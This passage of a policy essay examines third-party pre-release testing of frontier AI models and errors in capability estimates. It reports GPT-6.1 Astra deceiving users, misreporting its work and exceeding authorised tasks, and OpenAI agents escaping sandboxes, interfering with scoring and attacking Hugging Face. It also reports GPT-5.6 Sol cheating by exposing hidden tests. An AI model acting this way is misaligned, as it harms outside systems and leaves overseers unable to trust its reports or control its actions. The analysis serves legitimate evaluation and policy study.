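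Hurel and colleagues examined these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and rated how much each kind of access would help an attacker or lead to an accident. Some of their ratings are:

| What the assessor can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
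|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and see the output | Medium | Not applicable | Low |
| Read the weights and internal activity | High | Not applicable | High |
| Change the weights or safety controls | Medium | High | Medium |
| See the training data | Not applicable | Medium | High |

Someone who can only ask a model questions could still steal from it by distillation, which means training an imitation on its answers. Customers can attempt this with a released product, so giving an assessor a few weeks of access probably adds little risk, unless the assessor gets a version without safeguards, which customers never get. The lightest audits need mostly black-box access, so they avoid the worst risks of theft, but audits that could detect cherry-picked results need deeper access.

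Hurel and colleagues reject blanket restrictions and suggest controls for each risk. The developer can keep the weights in a secure enclave, hardware that isolates them from the rest of a computer system, and let the assessor work in an environment that blocks exports. Logins can expire automatically when the assessment ends. Developer and assessor can log and review each session and screen the staff involved, and their contract can require the assessor to delete data and report any breach. Such controls address what went wrong with LLaMA, which leaked after Meta had distributed the model without restricting access to the underlying software and weights.

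How well they would work is less certain. The severity ratings are expert judgements that the researchers describe as indicative, and most of their real examples come from outside third-party evaluation. The researchers want evaluators and developers to collect data on actual incidents and revise the ratings.

Contracts can also protect secrets. OpenAI requires assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and to get its written approval before they publish. It says it reviews their reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the result. But a company with the power to veto reports could use it to block embarrassing findings as well as to protect trade secrets. A law could let developers remove secrets from a report while leaving the assessor free to publish its overall conclusion.

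Testing can also harm people who aren't involved in it. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real companies' systems during misconfigured tests, some of them run by Irregular, a contractor that specialises in cybersecurity evaluations. Requiring third-party assessment would mean more tests, run by more organisations, some of them new to the work. If one cybersecurity test in 200 went wrong like this, a rule that added 50 such tests a year would cause an extra incident about every four years.

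That is a real cost, but leaving assessment to developers would not remove it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test too. The incidents are better evidence for strict rules on how anyone tests a model that can attack computer networks. A system of licensed assessors could enforce such rules. Hurel and colleagues already recommend checking an assessor's security before giving it access.

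### Rules that go out of date

Testers used to treat models as chatbots, asking a question and judging the answer. OpenAI points out that current models use tools and work through many steps. A law that had fixed the older method would now require tests that miss much of what models can do. Developers might also focus on passing the official test and neglect better ones. The Frontier Model Forum adds that these evaluations have no technical standards, which makes it hard to compare results from different assessors.

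Legislators can avoid some of this by requiring an assessment without prescribing the test. OpenAI's own advice, which suits both chatbots and agents, would be a good start. The company recommends that evaluation reports state what claim the test supports, exactly which system the assessors tested, what budget and elicitation they used, and how they checked for distortions such as cheating and refusals.

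Under flexible rules, a developer and a friendly assessor could choose an easy test and still comply. Somebody, probably a regulator with technical staff, would have to judge whether each test was good enough. Leaving assessment to developers does not avoid the problem, because they can change their own rules when it suits them. Anthropic could narrow its CB-2 threshold in 2026 because it had written the threshold itself. The alternative is external rules, which may lag behind the technology.

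### Delay, rivals and small firms

Developers release new models so often that even a short assessment could take up much of the time between releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 two months before Opus 5.5. The voluntary federal framework reportedly provides for testing up to 30 days before release, which would be half of that interval. The lightest audits described in the previous section take weeks to a few months, so an auditor could still be writing about one model when the next is ready.

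Delaying a release does less harm than it may first appear. Users still have the previous model, so a month's delay only deprives them of the new model's improvements for that month. Those improvements could matter a great deal if the model finds software vulnerabilities, because defenders would also have to wait. But developers can release a model in stages. Fortune reports that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and later added another 150 organisations. Assessors could test a model during a limited release like this, or start on early versions while the developer is still running its own tests.

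Competition is harder to deal with. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing fiercely for business customers. An American law could bind both, but it could not make Chinese developers wait. It could cover foreign models sold in the United States, though not open-weight models that people download from abroad. However, a delayed release need not delay research, because the developer could keep training its next model while assessors tested the current one. It would mainly lose revenue and feedback from users. Nobody knows whether losing a few weeks of revenue would change who leads in AI, but people who expect a close race will worry about it more.

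A requirement could also favour large firms. An audit costing $600,000, the upper end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the lightest kind, would take 0.06% of a $1 billion budget but 6% of a $10 million one. A law limited to the most capable models would spare most small firms, because few can afford to build such models. A shortage of assessors might be a bigger obstacle than price. If only a few organisations can do the work, companies with long-standing relationships with them could get their models tested first while a new entrant waited for permission to release. A government that imposed a requirement should therefore make sure there are enough assessors first, or allow a release if none is available within a fixed time.

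### GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that internal assessment can stop a release comes from OpenAI, which announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. OpenAI's own tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

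Jain described a trade-off between the new model's persistence and the risk that it would press on with something unsafe or unauthorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI put safety first and paused the release, although no law required it to, its annual developer conference was a day away and Anthropic was competing for the same customers. This counts against the view that a developer will always find a reason to release.

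OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence about capability estimates. Jain's reasons concerned what the model tended to do, not what it could do, so OpenAI did not have to conclude that the model had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back, because customers dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The incentive argument applies most strongly to rare disasters that would mainly hurt other people, and this decision did not test the argument in such a case.

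Outsiders also cannot tell from one shelved model how many others should have been shelved. In the earlier worked example, the developers correctly flagged 140 dangerous models but missed 60, and an observer who saw only the flagged ones would have thought the system was working well.

The timing makes it harder to generalise. On 20 September a different OpenAI model had got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company had then suspended much of its work with its most capable models. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny and might be less cautious at other times.

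Outsiders also cannot check the decision itself. GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not identify them. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. To find out whether the successor fixed the problems, an assessor would need to run the same two evaluations on both models, but OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 to the public.

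## The case that testing before release cannot show a model is safe

Supporters and opponents of a legal requirement both want somebody to test models before release, and mainly disagree about who should be in charge. Other critics think testing before release cannot show that a model is safe, whoever does it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this case in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which gave the newsletter its current name, makes resilience (the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it) their main answer to catastrophic risks. They still list the 2024 essay as foundational work in the newsletter's index, *At a glance*, although they have changed their minds about some of the risks.

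### Harm depends on more than the model

A criminal and a manager might ask a model for much the same email, telling an employee that a deadline is close and that she should click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop it from helping criminals is to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor say the same about biology, where most of the questions a weapons maker would ask are about ordinary bioengineering. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a propagandist, who could ask it to summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context himself.

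The harm also depends on existing defences. Say a model lets criminals send 10,000 extra phishing emails. Filters that stop 99% of them would let 100 through, while filters that stop 90% would let 1,000 through. The model would get the same test score in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want assessors to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with what people can already do using older models and other tools.

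The phishing example shows that a model often cannot recognise misuse. A capability estimate is still useful, because developers can act on it without relying on the model's judgement. For example, they can sell a model that is good at hacking only to vetted customers, whose identity provides some of the context the model lacks. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

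The model's abilities can also change the marginal risk of releasing it. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor cited work they had contributed to, which found that open models' ability to automate the search for software vulnerabilities added little risk. By September 2026 they called cyberattacks an urgent risk in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* and admitted that they had underestimated how quickly models could improve at them. Presumably the main change was in what the models could do, which is what a capability estimate measures.

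They also accept that studying the model makes sense when the worry is misapplication, such as people relying on a flawed model for medical advice. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied existing software. The five wanted independent evaluators to run tests of this kind.

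### The tested model and the model in use

An assessor may not get to test the version that customers receive. The UK AI Security Institute first tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* points out that the institute's later report revealed a substantial gap in ability between that version and the final one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the institute could not run the tests it needed to verify that the final configuration was effective.

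A model can change after release. The developer updates it or connects it to new tools, and customers build their own harnesses. Google's operating-system agents worked in a harness with specialised roles, subagents and a separate agent to catch cheating, so a test of the model alone would have missed much of what the agents could do together. If the weights are open, users can also train the model further and remove its refusals.

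A rule could deal with some of this by requiring a new assessment after any substantial change, but it would not catch changes that customers make. An assessor can allow for those only by testing with strong tools and treating a model that falls just short of a capability threshold as if it had crossed it, and a wider margin produces more false alarms.

### Harm before release

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks in separate sandboxes (closed test environments). Some tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work and tried to interfere with the scoring. They also got onto the internet, where many of them reached Hugging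 Face while searching for useful information.

A third-party test in the weeks before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they also paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were overconfident that companies would take basic precautions. They think known methods of AI control, which restrict an agent from outside instead of changing how it behaves, would have prevented the attack.

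A government could require an assessment before a developer uses a powerful model internally, not only before release. But someone would still have to run the first test, and this attack happened during a test. An outside check of the sandbox would probably have helped more than another capability estimate. Third parties have begun to do related work. Zvi's *AI #192* reports that METR red-teamed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found that it needed more work.

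### Models that nobody can recall

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and announced plans to release its weights. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that this posed little danger, because the model was not at the frontier and probably lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. If that judgement were wrong, Moonshot could not take back the weights once they were released, and no developer could monitor or ban the people running the model.

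This is at least as good an argument for testing before release as against it, since release is the developer's last chance to withhold the weights. The objection is that requiring tests in one country achieves little if a similar model soon appears elsewhere. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* adds that open models are already powerful enough for many attackers, so governments have to focus on the effects of misuse.

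A few months could still be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan describe voluntary evaluations before release as a fairly mild intervention that, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They object to what they call extraordinary interventions, and they judge how extraordinary a measure is by three features:

- It restricts an activity because of harms that people expect but have not yet seen.
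- It burdens companies that build a tool instead of the people who misuse it.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

They fear that a government determined to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would end up licensing each release and restricting open weights. A law that required only an assessment would have the first two features to some degree, but not the third. If the assessor or the government could also block the release, the law would be much closer to the licensing they oppose.

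### False confidence and the wrong harms

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, worries about assessments that look rigorous but achieve little. Bogen (2025) warned in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that people use words like "auditing" and "red teaming" for very different activities, which lets a company do a token assessment and claim that it has dealt with the risk.

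In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), she and two colleagues applied this to current proposals. They argue that a badly designed system could overlook the main ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

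A pre-release assessment of frontier models could fail in the same way. An assessor might spend weeks on biological weapons and none on whether the model treats job applicants fairly, which also depends on how each employer uses it. If the law then let the developer cite the resulting certificate as a defence in court, a rejected applicant could be worse off than with no assessment at all. These are reasons to define what an assessment covers and to keep developers from using it as a general defence against lawsuits. The group's critique is about how assessments are designed, and is compatible with requiring them.

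False confidence could also cancel out the benefit of a good test. In the earlier worked example, a second test with independent errors cut the number of dangerous models released from 60 to 18. If developers and customers then grew careless because every released model had a certificate, total harm would rise only if each of those 18 did more than 3.3 times as much damage as it otherwise would have. For the weaker test, which left 39 dangerous models, the threshold is about 1.5 times. A test that repeated the developers' errors would catch none of the 60, so any extra carelessness would increase total harm.

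### Proof of safety and evidence of danger

No test can prove that a model is safe, because testers cannot try every prompt, tool and user. A test can still provide evidence of how dangerous a model is likely to be, which is very useful to anyone deciding on safeguards. In the worked example, 20% of all the models were dangerous, compared with 64% (140 of 220) of those the developers' test flagged and 7.7% of those it passed.

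In practice, a model's success on a test is more informative than its failure. An assessor who sees a model break into a realistic copy of a company network knows it can do that, but a model that fails might succeed with a better harness. Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research also told NPR that a test result may not carry over to the real world, though he thought the findings could still be very meaningful.

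Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for testing. They expect that people will always be able to misuse a model, so they want red teams to find out which new attacks the best models make possible and to warn defenders early. They also want third parties to lead this work. A developer that builds the best hacking tool it can from its own model may learn that the model is dangerous but have no way to prevent the misuse, so it would be better off not finding out. This is close to the incentive argument for requiring third-party assessment.

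### What the critics would do instead

Kapoor and Narayanan think staged access, which limits a new model to trusted users at first, may help in the short run but cannot be the main defence when open models are so close behind. The developer also needs a capability estimate to know which models to restrict.

Monitoring how people use a model after release can help catch criminals, who are easier to spot from hundreds of requests than from one. The risk of a ban or prosecution may also deter some people. AI Snake Oil proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, but this would not cover people who run open models on their own computers. In 2024 there was also little reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it. Outside researchers can also continue testing after release, and Princeton's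 technology policy centre, CITP, reported calls at an expert workshop for legal protection for those who do.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report some serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty according to its purpose. Because developers report incidents after they happen, the reports can only help prevent later ones.

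Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Liability is harder to assign when customers misuse a model, and Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in 2024 that nobody had a good understanding of how to divide responsibility in such cases. Liability also deters companies least when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth.

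**Stronger defences.** Email filters stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. For cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan want to reward people who report vulnerabilities, and to run AI-assisted test attacks on the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids to find weaknesses before real attackers do. For biology, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tighter tracking of dangerous materials. These measures also protect against misuse of open and foreign models. But they require many agencies and businesses to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has a poor record of getting them to do so. It would be unfair to compare a flawed release gate with these defences as if they had already been built.

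### Assessing the company as well as the model

Supporters of third-party assessment can reply that auditors should examine the whole company and continue their work after release, as Brundage and colleagues propose. These auditors could inspect the sandboxes, check that staff act on monitoring alerts, and retest the model after an update.

This means conceding that a single test before release is not enough, and that what a developer does inside the company can matter as much as the release decision. It also brings the two sides closer, since Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, and somebody would have to check that the companies met them.

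The reply does not address harm that depends on people outside the company. An auditor at OpenAI cannot see whether a hospital has updated its computers or how a criminal uses an open model on a laptop. The auditor could still warn the hospital what to expect, but would have to test the model first.

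## How wrong capability estimates can be

Both developers and outside auditors can misjudge what a model can do. How much an outside test would help depends partly on the size and direction of these errors. Underestimating a model can lead people to miss a hazard, while overestimating it can lead them to raise a false alarm or use the model for tasks it can't do.

Several organisations measured errors in capability estimates in 2026, often by scoring the same model in two or more ways. Most published measurements cover puzzles and programming. Tests of dangerous capabilities can go wrong in the same ways, though not necessarily by the same amount.

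### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out each game's goal by exploring, and they score higher if they reach it in fewer actions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two headline scores, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The harnesses differed mainly in what they let the model remember. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction in long games. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Some of the results, with the cost of each run, were:

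| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra scored far higher with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. An assessor who had only the Standard harness could have turned up every other setting and still missed more than a third of the available score. A bigger budget would not have helped either, because the better runs cost less.

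OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both problems, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

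OpenAI ran this comparison itself and has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its finding. OpenAI also says it had previously traced surprisingly low scores on a public benchmark to a harness that dropped the model's reasoning, so this mistake is probably not rare.

Both of Astra's scores have a legitimate use. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with its maker's own features. The Provider Adapter score is usually the better basis for a capability estimate, because anyone with an account, including an attacker, can use those features. Comparisons that mix the two can mislead. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from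 a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement but smaller than those reports suggested.

A generous setup can also exaggerate a danger. OpenAI warns that testers who allow an attack too large a budget may overstate how likely or severe it is, and suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 5% of attempts. If an attempt costs $200, an attacker who keeps trying can expect to pay about $4,000 for a success, which a criminal gang could easily afford. If an attempt costs $200,000, the expected price is $4 million and few criminals would bother. The success rate is the same in both cases. (The sum also assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts.)

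### What counts as a success

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, the chance is 80% when t is a quarter of h. A model with a 12-hour time horizon would then complete 80% of three-hour tasks and half of 12-hour tasks.

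The curve depends on someone classifying each attempt as a success or a failure. That became difficult when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, because METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

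METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of handling the cheating attempts has a drawback. The usual rule underestimates Sol if the model could have done some of the tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits Sol with work it never did. Excluding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of that estimate is over five years of full-time work.

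The choice of scoring rule affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart had the time horizons of leading models doubling every four months. At that rate, changing the scoring rule shifted Sol's estimate by as much as about 18 months of progress would.

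METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, because an estimate can be wrong by a factor of 20 and still fall on the correct side of a distant threshold. But because its own test had failed, METR had to rely on OpenAI's numbers, and any errors in them carry over into its conclusion.

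Cheating by finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes some skill, so an assessor who marks the attempt as a failure at programming should probably also count it as evidence of hacking ability. METR thinks the amount of cheating can depend on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the instructions, so another assessor could get a different figure from the same model.

### When the test is too easy

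Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to measure the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated 12 hours for it, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy". The estimate was twice that for the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical accident.

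METR had already made the test harder in January 2026, when it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.5, the larger suite lowered the upper limit of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so success on one more changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

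Small decisions in the analysis also affect estimates more when a model is near the limit of what the test can measure. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its time horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less.

An ordinary benchmark underestimates a model that is too capable for it, because the model cannot score above 100% and looks no better than its nearest rival. A time horizon has no such cap, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

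The times people took to complete the tasks are uncertain too, and every time horizon depends on them. METR generally averages the times of the people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every time horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is one blogger's analysis, and AI wrote almost all of the code. The blogger also could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time as well.

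The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty therefore increases much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

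These results give more reason to trust the trend than the estimate for any one model. That helps forecasters, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model can do, and even a precise doubling time cannot show whether the model is above or below a capability threshold.

METR has since made its tests harder again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

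METR (2026) had already used such tasks in September to assess Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It ran five tasks, including a constrained contest in AI research and a set of conceptual arguments. METR called the work preliminary and did not try to check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Tasks like these are hard enough that a model better than the best current ones could still score higher. However, people have to judge some of the results, and they are more likely to disagree about whether an evaluation is useful than about whether a program runs.

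### Faulty tasks

Testers also make mistakes when they write the questions. OpenAI lists wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions, missing files and graders that require details not specified in the task, all of which can make a model look weaker than it is. Other mistakes, such as leaving the correct answer in the files, make it look stronger.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, had both kinds of error. Developers had long quoted scores on it when launching models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer would have scored about 84% if their tests rejected every correct solution.

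OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, which raises its score. There is no reason to expect this error to cancel out the one from faulty tests, which lower the scores of models that solve a problem properly. Prior exposure helps only the models that were trained on the problem, so the net error will differ from one model to the next.

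A company choosing a programming assistant has more to fear from an inflated score, since it may buy a model that cannot solve problems it has not seen before. Broken tasks are worse for an assessor looking for dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails one appears to lack the ability being tested. A safety team in a hurry has little reason to investigate that result, since it is reassuring.

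### From the test to the real world

Even a test with no faults can mislead if its tasks differ from the work the model does in practice. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

In its original study, METR acknowledged several differences between its tasks and ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that because of these differences the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. A computer can score every task automatically, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. The model does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone and rarely has to use a limited resource sparingly, and few tasks carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Lee adds that goals at work change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether a job was done well.

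*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares its extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that Google and OpenAI released about their own staff's use of AI. It reports that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated estimates were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the field might need as little as a tenth of the time. Even a full tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap. The longer figures are also extrapolations from a general index of capability, not METR measurements of the models concerned. Researchers also sometimes give a model vague or impossible requests, and the essay raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this by an amount that is a matter of judgement. The ratios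 of 33 and 41 are therefore best read as rough signs that benchmarks overstate usefulness, perhaps by a lot.

The risk is that people will use a model for work it can't do. A manager who read that a model could handle a day's programming might give it a day's work and get back something unusable.

The gap between test scores and real-world performance is less reassuring when the concern is misuse. An attacker can often tell whether a break-in worked and try again if it failed. Hacking is therefore closer to METR's automatically scored tasks than most office work is, and a high score on a hacking test may carry over fairly well to real attacks. A high score on a biology test seems more likely to carry over poorly, since results can take a long time to appear and someone has to do the work by hand.

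### The biology trial

The best direct evidence on this comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone, then compared how far each group got with a series of procedures in a real biology laboratory. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute any large difference between the groups to the models rather than to, say, more enthusiastic participants choosing to use AI.

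About four participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five (6.6%) of those without.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it doesn't show that the models are harmless. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to about 6 points higher. At the upper end, the models would nearly double the share of novices who finish.

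The researchers also pooled the results for the individual procedures, where far more people succeeded. They estimated that the models made success on a typical procedure about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests modest help, but the models might have made no difference, cut the success rate by a quarter, or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers did not plan this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

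To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need around 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial by Hong and colleagues had. A trial that size would be expensive, and the models it tested might be out of date before the researchers had written it up. The models Hong and colleagues tested, from the middle of 2025, are already out of date, so the results cannot show how much Mythos 5.1 would help a novice. They have even less bearing on Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which is about experts.

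The trial is still a reason not to treat written answers as a measure of practical help. Mythos 5.1 beat human experts on virology questions that included images, but a novice with the right answer may still contaminate the sample. Developers who relied only on such questions could overestimate what novices can do with the model's help. But a graduate who already has laboratory skills might benefit much more from the same answers.

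### Which errors a third party would correct

Whether an outside assessor would do better depends on the source of the error.

| Source of error | A third party could correct it by | It would share the error if |
|---|---|---|
| Weak harness | Trying the developer's best harness as well as its own | Both used the same generic harness |
| Rule for scoring cheating | Reading the model's attempts and giving the result under each rule | It accepted the developer's scores |
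| Test too easy | Writing harder tasks and keeping them private | It used the same public benchmark |
| Faulty tasks | Checking the tasks that models fail as well as those they pass | It trusted the answer key |
| Gap between test and real use | Running trials with people, or studying records of actual use | It had only test scores |

Outside assessors are most likely to catch scoring errors and faulty tasks, because finding them mostly takes patience and a willingness to read what the model did. The developer's staff could do the same work, but they have more reason to accept a convenient answer.

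Outside testers are at a disadvantage with the harness. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, the developer noticed that the independent organisation's harness was weaker than its own. If the developer has already flagged a model, an outside test with a poor harness does little direct harm, as long as nobody uses the low score to justify dropping the flag. If the developer's test was weak in the same way, the outside test adds almost nothing, as in the earlier example where a second test repeated the first one's errors.

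Everyone is likely to share the last kind of error for now, because few large trials exist and developers own most records of real use. METR had access to internal evidence during its 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts.

None of this shows how large the error typically is. People publish discrepancies when they are striking, so the errors for Astra and Sol are probably much larger than average. A better measurement would cover every model that the leading developers released over some period. Each developer would record its capability estimate before release and keep a copy of the model. A year later, several independent teams would retest the copies with the best harness then available and count how many models were above a threshold that their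 developer had judged them to be below.

The sample would be small, so even if the teams retested 30 models and found no missed hazards, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. Such a study would also be better at finding missed hazards than false alarms, because a model that fails again might still succeed with an even better harness. To find out how often developers overestimate the danger, researchers would need more trials like the one by Hong and colleagues, with more people and newer models.

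## Whether wrong estimates have led to misuse or misapplication

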